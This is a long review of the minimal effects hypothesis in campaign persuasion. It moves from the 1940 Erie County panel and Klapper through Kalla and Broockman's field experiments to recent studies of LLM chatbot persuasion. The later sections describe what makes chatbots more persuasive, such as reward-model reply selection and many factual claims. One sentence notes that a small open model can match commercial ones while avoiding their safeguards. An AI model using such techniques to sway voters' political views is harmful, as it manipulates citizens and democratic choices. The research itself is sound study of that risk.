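# The minimal effects hypothesis and worries about AI-driven persuasion

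## What Klapper claimed, and the first objections

The minimal effects hypothesis is the claim that media and campaign messages seldom change people's political attitudes or votes, and mostly strengthen opinions they already hold. The American communication researcher Joseph Klapper made the classic case for it in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), and the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman revived it in 2018 for US general elections. Since 2023, it has become a standard argument among people who think fears of AI propaganda are overblown. They reason that decades of advertisements, leaflets and broadcasts barely moved voters, so cheaper and more plentiful messages will barely move them either. Their opponents cite experiments in which chatbots persuaded people more effectively than campaign advertisements. How far the older finding applies to AI depends on what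 the researchers measured.

### Erie County, 1940

Much of the early evidence comes from a study of voters in one Ohio county, with about 43,000 inhabitants, during the presidential contest between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published the study in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. The figures below come from the complete Greek translation, *H επιλογή του πολίτη* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2025).

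Ordinary polls sample different people each time, so they cannot show which individuals have changed their minds. Lazarsfeld's team used a panel, interviewing the same people repeatedly. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), interviewers called at every fourth house in May 1940, and the team drew four matched samples of 600 from some 3,000 people. They interviewed the main sample every month from May to November, the last time just after the election. They re-interviewed each of the other three samples only once, in July, August or October, to check whether repeated interviews were changing people's views, and found little sign of this.

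The team also estimated each person's likely party from their economic status, religion and whether they lived in town or country. A rich Protestant farmer counted as a probable Republican and a Catholic laborer in the county's main town as a probable Democrat. They then compared what people said in May with what they said in October.

| What happened between May and October | Share |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement: kept the same voting intention | 53% |
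| Activation: undecided in May, then chose the party their background suggested | 14% |
| Conversion: ended up with the party their background made unlikely | 8% |
| Partial conversion: had a party in May, undecided by October | 6% |
| Reconversion: left an "unlikely" party for the likely one | 3% |
| No effect: undecided both times | 16% |

Lazarsfeld and colleagues called the 53 percent for reinforcement a maximum, because a voter who never wavered may not have needed reinforcing. They also thought the 8 percent for conversion was too high, because three facts about a person are a crude guide to political leanings. Most of the converts had not switched parties, since 6 of the 8 points were people with no preference in May. The other 2 points and the 3 percent who reconverted make up only about one person in twenty who went from one party to the other.

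Part of the explanation was selective exposure, people's tendency to seek out messages they already agree with. About two-thirds of the steady partisans saw and heard more of their own side's propaganda than of the other side's, while roughly one in five got more of the other side's. The keenest partisans were the most selective. The campaigns also had difficulty because the people easiest to convert paid the least attention to politics.

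Still, Lazarsfeld and colleagues concluded that the campaign had sped up a drift away from the Democrats that was already under way. In their panel, 21 percent of Roosevelt's earlier voters left the party in the 42 months between the 1936 election and May 1940. Another 8 percent left between May and October, a faster rate because that period was only about six months.

### Klapper's generalizations

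Klapper organized the findings of this study and many others. His article *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (Klapper, 1957) offered five "tentative generalizations" that his 1960 book applied more widely. He wanted researchers to stop picturing the media as a hypodermic needle that injects opinions into an audience, and to ask instead what part the media play among all the other influences on a person.

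Klapper's central proposition is that mass communication ordinarily works through mediating factors. Some are individual habits: people choose congenial messages (selective exposure), interpret what they hear to fit what they believe (selective perception) and remember the parts that suit them (selective retention). Others are social. People tend to belong to groups that share their opinions, and they take a risk by breaking with the group. They also take cues from "opinion leaders," acquaintances who follow the news closely, pass it on and tend to be especially loyal to the group's standards. Klapper thought it a reasonable conjecture that opinion leaders tend to reinforce existing opinions, but admitted that nobody had yet documented whether they do.

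Because these factors usually protect existing views, the usual result is reinforcement. Klapper wrote that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County and nine times as common in a study of Elmira, New York, in 1948. The Erie County ratio fits the table above if conversion means crossing between the parties (53 against 5). If it means what the Erie County study itself classed as conversion, the ratio is closer to seven to one.

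Klapper also described when the media do change people, though short summaries tend to omit this part of his argument. One case is when the mediating factors are absent. The media can be quite effective on a new issue because people have no settled opinion to defend, their group has no position, and opinion leaders have nothing to pass on. Similarly, in an experiment by Harold Kelley and Edmund Volkart, people accepted a message against their group's norms more readily when they did not much value belonging to the group.

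In the other case, the mediating factors themselves push toward change. German soldiers in the Second World War resisted American propaganda for as long as their units held together. When a unit disintegrated, loyalty to its norms no longer helped a man survive, and the same kind of appeal began to work.

The two remaining generalizations are that some effects seem to be direct, such as learning a slogan through repetition alone, and that a message's content and the setting in which people receive it also influence its effect.

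Reinforcement is itself an effect, and a valuable one to a party whose supporters are wavering, so Klapper was not claiming that the media have no effects. He limited his discussion of persuasion to short-term campaigns, leaving out the slow formation of values and most advertising of goods, and he described reinforcement as the dominant result where the media carry both sides of an issue. He wrote that perhaps the greatest danger of his own approach was the temptation of "blindly minimizing the effects and potentialities of mass communication."

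### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Everyone in the Erie County panel lived through the same campaign, so Lazarsfeld and his colleagues could count the people who changed their minds but could not tell how many would have done so without it. Their extra samples were only a check on the interviews. Later researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive a message or not. The persuasive effect is the average difference in attitude or vote choice between the two groups.

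Researchers measure persuasion in two main ways. In a field experiment, they test a real message on people in their ordinary lives. A campaign might canvass some randomly chosen households and not others, then survey both groups days or weeks later. Many people on the list never open the door, and those who do are also hearing from the other side. In a survey experiment, recruited participants watch an advertisement or talk to a chatbot at the researchers' request, and they usually answer questions straight afterward. Nearly everyone receives the message and it has little time to fade, so effects tend to be larger. The research available to Klapper already showed this gap, with controlled experiments often shifting attitudes and studies of actual campaigns finding little conversion.

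The same average effect can come from different changes among individuals. If a message raises a candidate's support by 2 percentage points, it may have won over two people in a hundred, or won over six and driven away four. Researchers also report a confidence interval, by convention at the 95 percent level, which gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If the estimate is 1 point and the interval runs from −2 to 4, the data are compatible with a small backlash, no effect, or a gain large enough to decide a close election. Such a result is weak evidence for minimal effects, and a narrow interval around zero would be much stronger evidence.

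### Did the early studies measure the wrong thing?

In 1978 the sociologist Todd Gitlin attacked the whole tradition in *Media Sociology*. He described its method as a search for "specific, measurable, short-term, individual" effects, and was not surprised that it led researchers to conclude that the media mattered little. He argued that the media's power lay in keeping things as they are by determining which groups look legitimate and which choices never come up. He therefore saw reinforcement, which earlier researchers had treated almost as a disappointment, as the main effect.

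Elihu Katz, whom Gitlin had criticized as Lazarsfeld's co-author on *Personal Influence*, replied at length in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld* (1987). He granted that the point about reinforcement was strong and that Klapper had noted it only in passing. But he denied that Lazarsfeld's group had ever reduced the study of media to short-run changes of opinion, and he questioned how anyone could test Gitlin's alternative, the idea that society would change faster without the media. Katz maintained that the findings still held for campaigns. That seems right, but Gitlin's objection still limits their scope, because evidence that advertisements convert few voters cannot settle what decades of news and entertainment do to a society.

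Agenda-setting research raised an objection that was easier to test. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign, and found that their ranking matched the emphasis in the news almost exactly. But editors could have been either leading their audience or following it. To test whether coverage influenced viewers, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder ran experiments, reported in *News That Matters* (1987), in which they edited television newscasts so that some viewers saw extra stories on a particular problem, such as defense. Those viewers came to think the problem more important and gave it more weight when they judged the president, an effect known as priming.

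Katz argued that Klapper's scheme could absorb these results. People see news about an issue as information rather than an attempt to persuade them, so they are less likely to resist it. This explanation preserves the theory but weakens the simple version of the hypothesis. A voter who thinks well of a president on the economy and badly on defense can turn against that president without changing either opinion, if the news keeps covering defense.

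### Effects that cancel out

John Zaller challenged the finding itself in a 1996 essay, "The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived." In a presidential election, both sides usually campaign heavily, and many of their messages reach the same voters. If each side wins over a tenth of the electorate, the polls will hardly move and an observer will conclude that the campaign did nothing. Zaller argued that researchers should look for the real size of the effects in cases where one side's messages reach voters and the other side's do not.

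Individual voters in Erie County changed more than the totals suggest. Between October and the election, the Democrats' share of those who chose a party only fell from 42 percent to 41 percent, but 13 percent of the 483 people whom Lazarsfeld and colleagues tracked didn't do what they had said they would. This only partly supports Zaller, because just 11 of those 65 people switched parties. Most of the rest either named a candidate and then stayed home or had been undecided in October. The table also doesn't show that messages caused the changes. But the six people who had meant to abstain and then voted said they did so because a Republican campaign worker had called on them at the last moment, and all six voted Republican.

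A randomized experiment partly answers Zaller. The opposing campaign reaches the treatment and control groups equally, so it does not cancel the difference between them, and if single messages had large effects, an experiment should detect them. But such an experiment usually measures the effect of one more message on top of everything else voters have heard. That effect can be close to zero even in a race where a candidate who stopped campaigning entirely would lose badly.

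### A misleading history, and a "new era"

Textbooks long said that media scholars first believed propaganda was all-powerful, then discovered minimal effects, then rediscovered strong ones. W. Russell Neuman and Lauren Guggenheim (2011) argued that this account is bad history and gets in the way of better theory. They examined citation patterns in 20,736 articles from five communication journals and found a more cumulative development, in which later researchers mostly added conditions and mechanisms to earlier work. Lowery and De Fleur offer a small example of how the textbook account arose. They present the Erie County study as a test of the "magic bullet" theory, in which propaganda affects everyone in the same way, but concede in the same passage that the researchers never set out to test that theory. The criticism doesn't change the evidence on campaigns, but it does mean that "minimal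 effects" was never a consensus that the media are weak.

Results from 1940 may not apply today. McCombs, in his foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's book, pointed out that they date from before television, when the vast majority of voters identified strongly with a party. Klapper's own reasoning implies that the media should gain influence as party loyalties weaken, and Katz reported that researchers gave this explanation for the media's growing political influence.

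W. Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar expected the opposite in "A New Era of Minimal Effects?" (2008). They argued that when network television dominated, millions of people with little interest in politics watched the evening news because nothing else was on, and so encountered views they had not chosen. Cable and the internet let people pick sources that agreed with them or avoid politics altogether. Bennett and Iyengar therefore predicted that messages would mostly reach people who already believed them, and that reinforcement would again be the rule.

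R. Lance Holbert, R. Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in 2010 that this took too narrow a view of persuasion, which includes forming and strengthening attitudes as well as reversing them. They also questioned whether choice leads to isolation, because people can prefer news they agree with without avoiding news they don't. The Erie County findings offer some support for this second objection. Even among voters who never wavered between May and November 1940, about a third did not get more propaganda from their own side than from the other.

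## Do campaigns change votes? The 2018 finding and its challengers

Kalla and Broockman (2018) revived the minimal effects hypothesis using dozens of field experiments on real campaigns, evidence that Klapper lacked. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, they gathered 40 existing studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, and television and online advertising, and added nine canvassing studies of their own. Most were randomized, though a few relied on natural experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of such contact on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

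Kalla and Broockman combined the existing studies in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise results. The figures below come from their 2017 preprint. Each is the change in support for the side that made contact, measured where possible among the people it reached.

| Type of contact | Persuasive effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of election day | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
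| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means contact wins over about 1 in 800 voters. Kalla and Broockman put the most optimistic reading of the evidence at 1 in 175.

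They also describe early contact and contact in primaries as having clear effects, but the intervals around both estimates include zero. One study of the 2014 Texas governor's race tested seven kinds of advertising and found little effect. Excluding it raises the estimate for early contact to 3.16 points (1.34 to 4.99). The evidence on ballot measures is stronger.

### The canvassing experiments

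Face-to-face conversation seemed the most likely way to change a vote, but the existing studies of it were very imprecise. Canvassers miss most of the people on their lists. If one person in five opens the door, researchers have to compare everyone on the list and then divide the difference by 0.2, which also multiplies the error by five. The estimated effect of one Pennsylvania canvass in the meta-analysis was −30 points, with an interval from −60 to just above zero.

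Kalla and Broockman got around this with a placebo. Their partner was Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO, the US labor federation. It first recruited voters by mail for an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that they wouldn't connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then visited these voters and gave everyone who came to the door the same opening. One randomly chosen group then heard a political message, in which the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to them and explained the candidates' records on it. The other group heard something unrelated. Working America then surveyed only the people who had answered the door, so the researchers could compare similar people in both groups.

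Four of these experiments measured support in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri. Kalla and Broockman converted the combined effect to about −0.25 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −2.2 to 1.7. When they pooled all the old and new studies of personal contact near a general election, they estimated an effect of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

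Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation. The same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and by 6 points in a special election in Washington state. It also raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in 2016.

### Party labels, old news and decay

Kalla and Broockman's explanation starts with the partisan cue, the party label beside a candidate's name. Most American voters now agree with their own party on the issues they care about, so the label leads them to much the same choice as a careful study of the candidates would. A campaign can tell them little that would make them vote for the other party. By the autumn, voters have also heard most of what a campaign could tell them from the news and have remembered what interests them. Messages can also work by reminding voters of a consideration, such as a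 candidate's record on jobs, but reminders have less effect when both sides have been pressing their best arguments for weeks.

One result from North Carolina fits this account closely. After talking with voters about the presidential and Senate races, canvassers left leaflets about two other contests. The leaflet for a state Supreme Court race, which had no party labels on the ballot, raised support by about 9 points, while the conversations about the presidential race had no detectable effect. However, some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they filled in the survey. Voters also know much less about judges than about presidential candidates, so the missing party labels may not fully explain the result. This difference in knowledge also complicates the comparison with ballot measures.

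The theory also predicts that a message sent early will work for a while and then fade, while the same message sent late will fail from the start. The table gives estimates from four relevant studies, in percentage points.

| Study | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor's race | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
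| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

The Texas advertisements were for Governor Rick Perry, and their effect disappeared within a week. The evidence that effects fade is fairly convincing across the studies. The evidence that late messages have no effect even at first is weaker, because the late estimates have standard errors of about 2 points. For the mailings, an effect of 1.6 is compatible with no change from the original 3.0. Kalla and Broockman report a statistical difference between early and late effects only for the Ohio study.

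### Two exceptions and several limits

Early contact is the first of their two exceptions, though it rarely matters on election day. The second occurs when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign works hard to find the voters who would object to it. In the 2008 Senate race in Oregon, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not know that the Republican incumbent disagreed with them. The letters raised support for the challenger by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). Few campaigns can copy the method, because most voters do not answer surveys.

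Working America used experiments to find persuadable voters. In North Carolina, it tested leaflets attacking the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to move toward the Democrat and white voters away, so the group took many white voters off its list. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman's summary for practitioners, reports that this kind of targeting gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. These gains are large, but the comparisons behind them were not randomized, and Kalla and Broockman warn that all the late exceptions could be flukes.

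Kalla and Broockman argue that Zaller's objection does not apply to their results because rival campaigns reach both the treatment and control groups in a randomized experiment. They argue that campaign contact has no average effect for rival campaigns to cancel.

The experiments still measure only the effect of one additional contact, so voters may already have been saturated. Kalla and Broockman tried to rule this out by pointing out that most voters had seen no other canvasser. In the election-day survey in their *Online Appendix*, about 24 percent of people whom the group had not canvassed remembered some in-person contact, but 92 percent remembered television advertising. Their answer works for canvassing but is much less persuasive for television. They also accept that many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign.

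They also say their evidence does not cover what happens when candidates change their positions or win better press coverage, and they agree that campaigns can raise turnout. They had little evidence on television and digital advertising. Both of their late-campaign studies of online ads involved candidates who lost by 20 points or more, and the confidence intervals extend several points either side of zero. They allowed that campaigns might find better tactics, and Kalla has since tested chatbots.

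### How much rests on one study

The narrow interval around 0.13 is the strongest part of the case for minimal effects, but most of its precision comes from a single study. A standard meta-analysis weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, so a study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. Applying this rule to the preprint's 29 estimates gives about 72 percent of the total weight to a mail experiment that the political scientist Alan Gerber published in 2004.

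In that experiment, a US House incumbent's campaign sent mail to randomly chosen wards. Gerber compared the wards' actual votes, which is why the estimate is so precise. The experiment supplies nearly three-quarters of the evidence on whether campaigns change votes, but the race is an odd one to rely on so heavily because the challenger was a "very weak opponent" who did not actively campaign.

Without Gerber's experiment, the average rises to about 0.4 points, or 1 voter in 230, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.2. The data are then compatible with an effect of a full point, enough to decide a close race. This weakens the claim that the effect is zero, but not the claim that it is small. The higher average also depends heavily on the Oregon mailing. If that study is also removed, the estimate falls back to about 0.1, with an interval of about −0.7 to 1.0. The estimate for personal contact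 does not change, because it never included Gerber's experiment.

The preprint is also inconsistent about the effect in Gerber's study, which is 0.01 points in the chart but 0.10 in the appendix. Using the higher figure would raise the overall average from 0.13 to about 0.19, which makes no practical difference.

The race has one advantage as evidence, which is that it was close to the one-sided case Zaller had asked for. The mail still had no measurable effect, though an incumbent who is already winning easily may have few voters left to convert.

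### Fox News

A partisan news channel is a different kind of one-sided message, and it can reach the same viewers every day for years. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied what happened when Fox News arrived. The channel launched in October 1996 and had to persuade local cable companies to carry it, often in place of another channel. By November 2000 it was available in about 20 percent of the towns in their data, and often one town had it and a neighboring town didn't simply because different cable companies served them.

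DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns with and without Fox News. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had it. They estimated the national effect at about 200,000 votes, which was probably enough to decide the 2000 election.

Towns did not get Fox News at random, so the channel may have gone to places that were already moving right. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that towns that later got it had not shifted toward the Republicans between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996. Still, their estimate of the channel's effect is sensitive to method, since an earlier draft of the paper found no effect.

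An average of 0.4 to 0.7 points is close to the top of Kalla and Broockman's interval, but it covers everyone in the town, and most people did not watch. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel convinced 3 to 8 percent of viewers who were not already Republicans to vote Republican. That estimate counts anyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch raises the range to 11 to 28 percent. The effect had not shrunk by 2004, and it extended to Senate candidates whom the channel hardly covered. Part of it came from higher turnout rather than from people changing their vote.

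This evidence is the hardest to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis. An experiment on one leaflet or one visit cannot detect the effect of years of slanted coverage. The Fox News effect also did not fade as the effect of Perry's advertisements did, perhaps because the channel stayed on the air.

Broockman and Kalla ran a randomized experiment on partisan news in *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes* (2022). They recruited regular Fox News viewers and offered a random group of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week, during September 2020. These viewers came to see the pandemic differently, grew more favorable to voting by mail and rated Donald Trump and other Republicans somewhat lower. When the payments stopped, they largely went back to Fox, and most of the changes faded. Even committed viewers could shift when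 their daily source of news changed, but they had to be paid to watch, so selective exposure was protecting their opinions, much as Klapper had thought.

### Television and digital advertising

Campaigns spend much more on advertising than on canvassing. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) examined elections between 2000 and 2018 for offices ranging from president to state treasurer. They compared changes in advertising with changes in the vote, and also compared places on either side of the border between two television markets, where similar voters see different amounts of advertising.

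A study of campaign advertising found that ads matter at every level, but have much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. According to the abstract on Election Law Blog, ads work mainly by persuading voters, not by turning out supporters. HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?* cites an estimate from an earlier version of the research that running 1,000 more ads than the opponent gains a candidate 0.2 points of the vote. The effect per ad is tiny, but the last two presidential contests in Wisconsin before that article appeared were each decided by about 0.7 points.

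Campaigns' own tests support the same conclusion. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) obtained the complete archive of the testing company Swayable. It covered 146 survey experiments, with more than 500,000 respondents, on 617 advertisements from Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. Because the archive was complete, campaigns could not have skewed the results by sharing only their successes.

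In surveys, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the lower-level races of 2018, 1.2 points in those of 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues expected the effects to be much smaller in the field. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* quotes a calculation from the article's appendix in which they are about 100 times smaller, so that an effect of 1.5 points in the survey corresponds to 0.015 points in the field.

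Hewitt and colleagues also found that some advertisements worked much better than others. The standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.4 points in 2018 (corrected from 1.5 in the errata), 0.5 in the lower-level races of 2020 and 0.3 in the presidential race. An ad could easily be 50 percent better or worse than average. Standard theories, such as the idea that negative ads or new facts work best, did little to predict which ads would succeed, and what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. Testing was the only reliable way to find out. In their simulations, a campaign would benefit from spending more than 10 percent of its media budget on experiments. Such testing mostly helps rich campaigns, which can afford to show a winning ad to millions of people.

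Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck had reached a more skeptical conclusion in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (2020). They ran 59 survey experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 people. The average effect on vote choice was around 0.7 percentage points. They also looked for large effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground states, but found none. The two sets of results are fairly close, since both put the average effect in a presidential race below one point, and a smaller study could easily miss a spread of 0.3 points. A spread of that size matters a great deal to a campaign choosing which ad to buy, but has little bearing on whether advertising controls elections.

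### Where voters know less

The size of campaign effects seems to depend on what voters already know. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (2023), Broockman and Kalla tested this with messages from the 2020 presidential campaign. Information about Joe Biden moved people more than information about Donald Trump, whom voters knew much better. Both candidates had a party label, so the label alone cannot explain this difference. Specific claims also moved people more than vague ones.

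In both the television and Swayable results, effects were larger for lower offices than for the presidency. Campaigns moved support by several points in the Philadelphia mayoral primary and the ballot measures, which had no party labels. Klapper had made a similar exception for new issues.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "campaigns have minimal effects." Close to a general election, one more campaign message changes very few votes when the candidates are well known and voters know their parties, though it may change enough to decide a close race. The same kind of message can change considerably more votes when voters know little about the choice or have no party label to guide them.

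## The case that AI persuades better than campaigns do

The field experiments behind the 2018 finding tested the methods campaigns had at the time, such as a leaflet, an advertisement or a few minutes with a canvasser. A chatbot can talk with a voter for ten minutes and answer each objection with new facts. If leaflets fail because they contain little that voters haven't already heard, evidence about leaflets may not predict how well a chatbot persuades.

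The leading explanation for why chatbots might persuade better than canvassers is that a chatbot can fit far more information into a conversation. Conversation alone can't explain the difference, because canvassers also talk with voters, and Kalla and Broockman found that canvassing had no detectable effect close to a general election.

The experiments that test this are all survey experiments, and most measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A 10-point effect on such a scale is an average shift, which could mean that everyone became a little warmer toward a policy. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Kalla and Broockman's figures are shares of voters, so they are not directly comparable with these effects.

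### Why facts mattered more than the size of the model

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies. The researchers tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. On average, across all the versions tested, the models moved opinion 9.4 points toward their side.

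The study was designed to find out what makes a model more persuasive. The table shows how much each change added, in points.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
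| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.26 (not clearly above zero) |

Developers can make a chatbot more persuasive through post-training, the further training they give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. One method used a reward model, a second AI that learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group without much money could build a persuasive chatbot and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

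Personalization added little, even when the models had information on a participant's age, party and reasons for holding an opinion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that tailored messages from GPT-4 were no more persuasive overall than untargeted ones. These findings give little support to the popular fear of AI that works out each voter's weak points.

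Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained much of the pattern. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts raised its number of claims from fewer than 10 to more than 25. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effects across the study. But the researchers randomized the models and prompts, not the number of claims, so something else that came with the claims could have caused part of the effect.

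The evidence is less settled on whether conversation itself helps. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. In the larger UK study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and a conversation with the same model moved it nearly 3 points more, so the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. The UK result deserves more weight because a smaller experiment could easily miss a gain of nearly 3 points.

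### From issues to candidates

Many people hold their policy opinions loosely, while the minimal effects finding is mainly about candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues therefore tested persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections, they randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

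In the US, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters less. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points, close to the effects on UK issues. The smaller American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's theory, since by the autumn of 2024 few voters had much left to learn about Trump. A 4-point change in preference could also change almost no votes.

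Lin and colleagues judged the effects they measured to be larger than those of typical video advertisements. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the UK one, told Scientific American that the findings count against the view that people's political opinions are extremely hard to change. However, the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with other participants, and a fair comparison would need to test AI and advertisements in the same experiment.

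### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Kalla has run that comparison twice, with different results. For the first, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 5,198 Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

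The team also estimated the cost of persuading one voter outside a survey. For both methods, they started from the 5-point effect that remained weeks after the first experiment.

- **Advertisements:** They assumed that a real online ad would have only 1 percent of its effect in the survey, which means persuading 1 viewer in 2,000. At 5 cents a view, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter.
- **Chatbots:** Getting someone to have a conversation cost between $2.39 on Prolific and $3.68 through Meta advertisements. If 1 conversation in 20 succeeds, the cost is $48 to $74.

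This comparison makes chatbots look cheaper under assumptions that heavily favor them. The 1 percent figure was the lowest guess from the 12 experts the team surveyed, and the team applied no discount to the chatbot. With the median expert's figure of 14 percent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance. The calculations also count people as persuaded voters if they changed their opinion about tuition, whether or not that changed their vote.

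Chatbots were harder to scale up as well. The team estimated that chatbot conversations with all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would persuade about 5,500 people, compared with 21,000 for a month of YouTube advertising. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods.

Ten months later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reported that newer models had become more persuasive than the advertisements. They tested seven models on 19,145 people across two experiments. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average and the advertisement by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9.

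The minimum-wage comparison is the weaker one. A technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers took its effect from their 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. Their second experiment tested later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had no advertisement group. The direct evidence that AI persuades better than an advertisement therefore covers only one issue, though the difference there was clear.

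Better models may not fully explain the reversal, because the instructions changed too. In 2025 the chatbots followed a long prompt, modeled on canvassers' training, that stressed listening and building rapport. They wrote a median of about 260 to 280 words per conversation. In 2026 they were given either a plain instruction to persuade or one that emphasized information, and they wrote 614 words in the first experiment and 757 in the second. The UK study had found that a canvassing-style prompt worked worse than telling a model to be as persuasive as possible.

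### Chatbots against expert humans

A skilled person is a harder test for AI than an advertisement, because a person can respond to objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who talked by text with either a human or an AI without being told which.

The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more (3.1 to 6.1). The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5), though the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. None of the 275 people who argued against the AI in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

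Next the researchers tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about 1 point, which could be chance. Limiting the AI to human speed and length worked much better. Debaters had typed about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

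The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is the best evidence for the information explanation, because the researchers assigned the limit at random. At equal speed and length, the AI was no better at arguing than the best humans. So its advantage may be smaller in speech, which is how canvassers normally work, because nobody can take in 300 spoken words in a second.

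Kalla's 2026 study gives some reason to doubt the role of facts in persuasion. Chen and colleagues used the information prompt that had worked best in the UK and found no overall gain. It helped the Claude models slightly but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive, while those that suggested an action, such as signing a petition, were associated with larger shifts. The results may differ from the UK's because recent models already make plenty of claims without a special prompt, so asking for more adds little.

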